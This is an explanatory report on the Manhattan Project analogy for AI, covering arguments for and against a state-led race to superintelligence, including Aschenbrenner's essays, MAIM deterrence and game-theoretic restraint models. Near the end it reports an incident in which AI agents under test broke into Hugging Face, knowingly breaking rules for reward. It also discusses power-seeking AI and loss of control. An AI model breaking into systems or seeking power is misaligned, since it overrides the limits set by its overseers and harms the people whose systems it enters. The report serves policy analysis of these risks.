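# The Manhattan Project analogy for AI: state-led races, leads and lags

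## What the Manhattan Project was and how AI came to be compared with it

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States Army took charge of it in 1942, and Britain sent scientists. In July 1945 the project tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and the next month American aircraft dropped two more, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project is the standard example of a crash programme, a state-directed effort that spends heavily to reach one technical goal as early as possible. Since 2024 officials, companies and researchers have compared the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with it, mostly in arguments about who must develop such AI first.

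"There" usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though some definitions are far more demanding than others. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. Both are vaguer goals than the Army's bomb, which had clearly worked when it exploded in the New Mexico test. People who agree on everything an AI system can do may still disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

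### What a bomb needed

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010), traces the discovery of fission to the Berlin laboratory of Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann. Just before Christmas 1938, they found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. The pieces weighed less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass had turned into energy.

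Each split also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. The reaction produces heat and electric power if it is controlled, and an explosion if it is not. Fission was therefore a dual-use technology from the start, meaning it had both civilian and military uses. AI is also dual-use, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in.

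The difficulty was separating uranium's isotopes, which are variants of the same element with different weights. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can. The two behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them, and engineers had to use a weight difference of just over one per cent. Uranium with a raised share of uranium-235 is called enriched.

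The second route was to use plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a nuclear reactor and can also power a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel, but this requires large reactors, and in 1942 none existed. Both routes depended on costly, unproven processes, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains, so the project pursued both. Enriched uranium and plutonium are called fissile material, which means they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

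The last step was to build the weapon itself. A chain reaction sustains itself only in a large enough quantity of material, called the critical mass, and a bomb has to reach that condition suddenly, at the moment of detonation. For uranium, the designers used a simpler "gun" method. In 1944 they found that it would not work for plutonium and turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core until it is dense enough to react. According to the Department of Energy's *Implosion Design*, the idea was straightforward, but the explosives had to work with great precision. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, developed both types in about 28 months, according to *The Road to Trinity* (Whitacre, 2020). Its scientists trusted the uranium design enough to skip a full-scale test, but they were less sure of the plutonium design and tested it successfully on 16 July 1945 at a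 site they called Trinity.

The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the United States. In this report, a lead is the time between one side reaching a stated capability and a rival reaching it, and the same interval is the rival's lag. The capability has to be stated because the choice can change who was ahead. The United States led in testing a bomb, but Germany led in discovering fission and never built one.

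### Where the money went

Most of the Manhattan Project's money was spent outside Los Alamos, although popular accounts focus on the physicists there. The table shows spending to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated the percentages from the same figures in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

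| Site or item | Purpose | Million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly raw uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Work outside the main sites | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
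| Heavy water plants | A reserve material for the reactors | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the two sites that made fissile material. A single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, known as K-25, cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for "plant" rather than "operations". The official historians who used these categories did not define them, but Wellerstein takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off costs, and concludes that the country was paying for a weapons production system and not just for three bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made much the same point to Congress in 1945, saying that the bomb could not have been built without scientists but that scientists alone could not have built it.

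Haste accounted for part of the project's cost. Oak Ridge ran three enrichment technologies at once because nobody knew which would work first. Work on the huge plutonium complex at Hanford began only six months after ground was broken on the pilot plant that was meant to guide it. A programme with more time could have tried one method and learned from it before building a full-scale plant.

Wellerstein offers a few reasons why people remember the project as a triumph of physics, and one matters for anyone using it as a model. When the government published its account in 1945, the physics was easiest to release because physicists all over the world already knew the basics. The account left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants, which were the hard part.

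The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2012 money, which was a little under one per cent of what the United States spent on the war. On Brookings' figures, its cost through August 1945 was less than a third of the cost of the country's tanks. Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944, according to accounts that Stan Norris, a biographer of the project's commander, posted in reply to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

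Employment followed the same curve, peaking at 125,310 in June 1944, only 22 months after the Army set up its organisation for the work. Most accounts cite that peak, but it undercounts the people involved because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 per cent a month, mostly through resignations. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, one American in every 250, worked on the bomb before the end of the war. The estimate rests on an assumed average rate of replacement. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand at most at any one time.

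### How the project began

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed the German government was backing such research. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces the passage in which Einstein imagined a single bomb, carried by boat, destroying an entire port. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the President, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt worried about the cost, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next day and set up a committee.

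The committee achieved little. A British study by a group of scientists codenamed MAUD changed minds in Washington after it reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime science, in July 1941. The group calculated that ten kilograms of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. It mattered a good deal that Bush and Roosevelt both took these scientists seriously, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. The group was right that a bomb was possible, but it took four years instead of two. They had also dismissed plutonium, which was used in the bomb tested at Trinity and the one dropped on Nagasaki.

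According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and the President told him to move as fast as he could but to stop short of production. An American review in November broadly confirmed the British result but with much wider error bars, putting the critical mass anywhere between 2 and 100 kilograms. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later. On 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned Bush's papers with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that Bush keep them in his own safe.

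On 13 August 1942 the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, first headquartered in New York, and the project took its name from the district. The officer in charge moved cautiously, and the scientists complained. On 17 September the Army replaced him with Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain the Tennessee site and won a higher priority for materials, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*. He judged every later choice by whether it would produce a bomb sooner.

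Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that no single decision created the project, and that earlier commitments had made the December one almost inevitable. The dates support this, since more than three years passed between Sachs's visit to the White House and the order to build, and the Trinity test followed about two and a half years later.

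### Secrecy and oversight

Very few of the people who worked on the project knew what it was for, and Congress knew hardly more. Bush had told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and the early money came from discretionary funds the President controlled. Officials turned away members of Congress who tried to audit the project. Eventually they told a small group of politicians about it, so that the group could approve further requests and keep colleagues quiet. Wellerstein gives this account in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* and argues that secrecy affected everything else about the project.

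Secrecy hid the project's rising cost and its change of purpose. Bush guessed $400 million when he sought approval for an expanded effort, and the final cost was five times that. The scientists had begun the work to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. Officials came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Near the end, a group of scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of this change. The people in power, fewer than a dozen of whom dealt with wartime policy, never took their proposals seriously.

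Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply, even though its secrecy shut out Congress. This makes it an awkward precedent, a point Wellerstein raises in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists when criticizing people who invoke the project lightly. He accepts that another such project might be justified, but only by a danger comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb.

### How the comparison reached AI

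Calls for "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union fell, according to word counts in Google's scanned books. By the time Wellerstein wrote, people wanted one for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, and generally meant only a lot of public money. With AI, the phrase recovered some of its older meaning. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, so the phrase again involved a named rival and a definite goal. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Press reports, including CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, compared it to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. In October 2026 Trump named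 the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Someone who says that AI needs a Manhattan Project, or already has one, is normally making four claims at once:

- States lead the work, or ought to.
- Rival states are racing each other to the same goal.
- The first to arrive gains decisive power over the rest.
- Getting there sooner is worth the price in money, secrecy and mistakes.

These four claims are separate, though they seem to go together because the people who built the bomb believed something close to all four. Any of them can be false while the others are true. A government could run the largest programme in the world without a serious rival. A country could also win a real race by several years and then find that the technology did not make others do as it wished.

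## The case for a state-led race to build superintelligent AI

The best-known case for a Manhattan Project for AI is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a researcher whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired. Aschenbrenner accepts all four of the claims that the phrase implies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis, so he stood to gain if people believed him, though that does not settle whether he is right.

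### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner starts from the steady improvement of AI models as developers train them with more computing power (compute). He estimates that the compute behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute, add another half. Together they give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four years. Extending that trend made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" to him. But the trend only measures what goes into a model, so he has to assume that models' abilities will keep pace, as they had in earlier models.

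Aschenbrenner next argues that AGI would take over AI research and speed it up enormously. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's outline of the essays, gives about one year as the time between AGI and vastly superhuman systems. Aschenbrenner calls this rapid progress an intelligence explosion, and his military argument depends on it.

Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, with the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He claims that a lead of one to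 three years in superintelligence could give the same advantage.

He converts three years to thirty by estimating that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each calendar year would then bring ten or more years of progress at the ordinary pace, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the technological gap behind Iraq's defeat.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a much shorter lead might be enough, writing that if the intelligence explosion is rapid, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He argues that a few months might separate AI at roughly human level from AI far beyond it, and that the first such systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had deployed them widely. This argument requires faster acceleration than the Gulf War comparison does, because at ten years of progress per year, a six-month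 lead amounts to only five years of progress.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. These are guesses about weapons that nobody has built, but the leader could not dominate a nuclear-armed rival without such weapons.

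He also has to show that China could compete, because in 2024 he rated its models as no better than those of second-tier American companies. He gives two ways it could. One is to outbuild the United States. China could already make chips of the generation used to train earlier American models, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The other is to steal the algorithms. He thought security at American companies was so poor that they would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months.

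Aschenbrenner concludes that the government has to take charge. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he writes in a summary that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reprinted, and he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he both calls for such a project and expects one. The advice could be good even if the prediction fails.

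### Why he wants a long lead

Besides military dominance, another reason for wanting to be first is fear of what a dictator would do with superintelligence. Past dictatorships have ended partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders. A robotic army and police force would always obey one leader, so Aschenbrenner thinks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could make its rule permanent. He says he does not know the party's intentions and bases his case on its record and on the danger of trusting anyone with that much power.

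The third reason is safety. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that AI far more capable than people will do what they want. During an intelligence explosion, a developer might need to stop for six months to check its systems, or divert much of its compute to making them safe. A country that is two years ahead could do this without losing its lead, unlike one that is only two months ahead. On this view, a close race is dangerous, and a country can avoid one by building a large lead over its rival.

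Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty as an alternative to the race. If a lead of a few months brings dominance, any party could cheat by secretly starting a crash programme, and everyone would know it. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He says the United States did the same with nuclear weapons when it offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for a promise not to build bombs. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because neither superpower had won the nuclear race when they agreed to keep the bomb from other countries. The Soviet Union helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dates from 1968, 19 years after it got the bomb.

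### How his forecasts have fared

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach (2026) scored Aschenbrenner's predictions as of 21 May 2026. By his count, most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones had not come true. The leading AI companies had not merged into a national effort, the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports. This is one person's scorecard, and it predates President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force". Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AGI by 2027 and a government project by 2028 remain open. He also expected the key secrets to leak by June 2026, but outsiders have no good way of knowing whether they did.

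Aschenbrenner expected dramatic advances in AI to "wake up" both the American and Chinese governments. The advances came, but as of May 2026 Washington had not responded as he predicted. This is a reason to be less confident in his forecast about Beijing, a part of his argument that relies on the same reasoning.

### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the idea first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members, from both parties, voted for the report.

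The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second criterion is closer to superintelligence, because a system could match people in every domain without surpassing the best of them at anything.

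*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, names two specific measures. One would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company is more likely to build a plant for the government if the government can commit beyond the next budget.

The other measure would have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders. The rating only requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described it as a way to give AI programmes top funding and resources. Groves had won a similar priority for the Manhattan Project.

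The commissioners wanted the state to pay private companies and remove obstacles for them, which is much less than the Army did at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Their recommendation includes no budget, deadline or director, and it does not call for a government laboratory.

The commissioners' stated reason was that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will "tip the balance of power in its favor". They also cited an estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and China's plans to use AI to find targets, guide weapons and speed up military decisions. These are reasons to care about AI in general. The commissioners made the same first-mover argument for quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and did not explain why only AGI needed a Manhattan Project.

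### The dispute over the evidence

On the day the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked in the report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

The chapter's section on AI supports his view. The commission shows that China wants to lead in AI, citing a 2017 government plan to do so by 2030, more than $150 billion in state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and a target of raising national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. It also shows that China is behind. Industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind American systems, and the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, put the gap at two years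 or more. The head of Baidu, another Chinese technology company, complained that the country had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. A government might act this way to build an AI industry without aiming at AGI.

Lovely also listed technical errors, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and a description of OpenAI as a model. These errors suggest that no specialist checked the draft, but they are irrelevant to what China is doing. He compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens.

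Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. In the online discussion that followed, one reader replied that a plan published in 2017 reveals little about a policy that Beijing might have adopted recently and in private. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. It carries some weight, since the commissioners had heard from 59 witnesses that year. But the chapter does not suggest that they set out to investigate AGI, and they did not publish everything they knew. They had received classified briefings and put some of their findings in a classified annex.

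Aschenbrenner's essays, written before the dispute, contain a stronger reply. He says that China had not yet woken up to AGI in 2024 but would as the technology advanced, and that the United States should plan on facing an all-out Chinese effort. Evidence that China was not racing in 2024 does not refute this argument. But the argument depends on a forecast of China's decisions, so a commissioner who accepts it should say that China may race, not that it is already racing.

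### Funding, controlling and racing

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI often conflate three proposals: that the state should fund AI, that it should control AI, and that it should race to build superintelligent AI. Each proposal depends on different premises.

The case for government funding depends least on having a rival. A government can pay for AI because it wants better medicine or cheaper energy, and the Genesis Mission is largely a programme of this kind. But AGI development may not be short of money. According to The New Atlantis, spending on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo moon programme each peaked at about 0.4 per cent of national income, or roughly $100 billion a year today. The magazine compares that sum with Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners are building with private capital.

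The main arguments for state control are that AI could be stolen and that it is dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the first argument most bluntly, claiming that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and that the government cannot let this continue. It also concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Someone could accept all of this and want the state to take control in order to slow AI development.

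The case for racing requires much more than a belief that AGI matters militarily. China must be able to arrive first or soon after, the first to arrive must gain power that others cannot counter, and the United States must be able to keep what it builds. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University's press, expects AI to surpass human ability within a decade or less and totally disrupt war. He also argues that conventional military and strategic frameworks cannot contain or manage it, which is a problem for the argument that the Pentagon should build it first.

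The case for a state-led race depends mostly on an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner says that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, and that AGI is different only because it would speed up every other kind of military research at once. Without that acceleration, a lead in AI would be one advantage among several, and a crash programme would be much harder to justify.

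If China can copy a finished model, American spending also speeds up China's progress, and Aschenbrenner warns that a less cautious China could then overtake the United States. His most urgent advice is therefore to secure the companies' laboratories. Neither of the two measures the commission specified would make theft from them harder.

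## The case that such a race would defeat its own purpose

Some opponents of a Manhattan Project for AI accept its advocates' main premise, that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others. But they think a crash programme would be a mistake because rival governments would believe the same thing and act on it. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

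### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that learned its rival was close to superintelligence could not safely rely on a promise that the rival would use the technology only for peaceful purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues think a threatened government would try to wreck the project before it was finished, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it has little reason to try.

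The sabotage could start quietly, with spies and with insiders or hackers who tamper with a model's training. If that failed, a rival could openly use cyberweapons against data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, missiles. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a large AI project would be an easy target. Its data centres would hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

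The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM the rival strikes before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say a closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development. They expect the standoff to hold only for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

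*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would begin this way. A lead of a few months matters much more if the leader's AI is improving itself at machine speed, so a rival would have the most reason to attack at that point.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper never makes clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In their later reply, Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both. They predict that states will want to sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone advises, and they recommend that governments prepare by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, using mild forms of sabotage first, allowing inspections and leaving their data centres unfortified.

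### Detection, red lines and escalation

A country has to detect a dangerous project before sabotaging it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear missiles are easy to see coming, whereas a government might hide a data centre or spread the work over many sites. Even if the project were public, outsiders might not be able to tell how capable its AI was.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the standoff would be stable only if states could see much of each other's work. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They say visibility is probably high today, because training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes many thousands of advanced chips. But the standoff would also need a strange level of security, high enough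 to keep terrorists from stealing AI projects' models yet low enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and need little encouragement to spy on AI. They also suggest using chips that report their location and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. The inspections would need the suspected country's cooperation. Without inspections, MAIM rests on espionage, and a government that misread its intelligence could attack a project that posed no threat.

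Critics also doubt that anyone could draw a clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. This line is clearer than "AGI", but people could hand over the research to machines gradually, and an outsider might never be able to tell when it stopped needing humans.

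The time available for a response is also in dispute. *Refining MAIM* questions whether states could monitor AI progress and stop it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, in MIRI's essay, warned that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections give months to years. Aschenbrenner's estimate of about one year supports them on this point, but it also makes a crash programme look more vulnerable, since a rival would have most of that year to attack.

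Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. But a national blackout would be unmistakable. AI research has no equivalent event, so a vague threshold for retaliation is more dangerous there.

The most serious objection is that the threat may not be credible. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. An attack might also fail, because a country can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere.

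Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organisation, argue that a country threatened with an attack on its AI programme might as well carry on and hope the attack never comes, because it would lose the programme either by giving in or by being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument in their reply.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help. A determined country would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They also say that critics wrongly blame MAIM for a danger of escalation that comes from the race to superintelligence itself. This is a fair argument against a crash programme, but a weaker defence of MAIM as a source of stability. Barnett and Scher, relying on their own judgement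 rather than measurements, rate the risk of war as "high" both for an American national project and for a world of mutual sabotage threats.

Two of the three RAND critics, Mazarr and Mueller, have also proposed remedies. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Their advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

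### What follows from the racers' own premises

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence should expect the race to bring war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals even if they combine. This would require sudden progress and an AI that could overcome nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand all this and put their own survival first. The paper does not argue that either assumption is true.

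"The Manhattan Trap" makes an argument about war close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but also considers how a country could race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the country would have no need to hurry. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and researchers involved. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which requires a very close race and leaves no time for safety. Rivals who can steal the work can keep up easily, as the Soviet Union did by spying on the original Manhattan Project, while those who cannot steal it have more reason to attack.

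Aschenbrenner answers the first of these cases by arguing that China had not grasped the importance of superintelligence in 2024 but would do so later, so the United States could use the interval to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival as either aware or unaware, and their argument is weaker if the rival becomes aware late. But the United States would then be most exposed to attack just as its project neared completion.

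Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over something that looks harmless. The nearest precedent supports their doubts, since some Americans urged a preventive attack on the Soviet nuclear programme but no president ordered one. However, Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

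War could also come without a deliberate decision to stop the other side's AI. Governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles and aircraft, and tests of what it can do are unreliable, so two countries could each believe they would win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A country falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines; the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and an AI race would make a crisis there harder to contain.

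War is one of the three risks named in the title of the paper by Rendall and colleagues. Another is that the United States loses the race, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. The third is that humanity loses control of superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues consider this the worst of the three and the only one that earlier arms races did not pose.

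Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' premise makes loss of control both worse and more probable, though they do not say how likely it is. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. It could gain such a lead only by improving extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to work out how to control it. Methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on one that was many times more capable. A race would make control even harder by drawing money and people away from safety research.

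Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They take the incident as a sign that today's systems will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incident is better evidence than the survey's forecasts because it actually happened, although keeping a superintelligence under control would be a different problem.

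Aschenbrenner uses the danger of losing control as a reason to race, since a country with a long lead would have time to stop and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of such intent in the Trump administration, which has declared its aim of global AI dominance. A different president might use a lead more carefully, but the people who start a crash programme cannot choose who will be in charge when it succeeds.

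Katzke and Futerman's third danger arises even if the United States wins and keeps its AI under control. The company, official or project leader controlling the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner's fear of a robotic army that never refuses an order therefore applies to the United States as well as China. Katzke and Futerman suggest that AI might have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Nobody has worked out how to do this, and a rushed, secret project would leave little time for public debate about it.

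### When restraint is rational

A supporter of racing could accept all these dangers and still argue that the United States has no choice. That argument assumes the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race.

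As an invented example, suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, mutual restraint is worth 6 and disaster is worth 0. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so if the chance of disaster is d, racing alone is worth 10 × (1 − d) on average. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if d is below 40 per cent.

Suppose also that losing to a rival is worth 2, that each country has an even chance of winning if both race, and that disaster is equally likely whether one country races or both do. The table gives the average value to one country.

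| What the two countries do | 20% chance of disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This country races alone | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 4.8 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 1.6 | 1 |

With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (4.8 rather than 1.6), so both countries race and get 4.8 each, although they could have had 6 each by holding back. With a 50 per cent chance, the race is a trust dilemma, in which the country does better by making the same choice as its rival.

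The country still has to guess what its rival will do. At a 50 per cent chance of disaster, holding back is the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At 80 per cent, that threshold falls to one-sixth. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms and conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back while the other races. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

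These results depend on what the governments believe. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even if the true figure is 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much trust restraint can require. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders regard both outcomes as equally bad, they will build unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that the added dangers of war and domestic upheaval make restraint more attractive than this example suggests.

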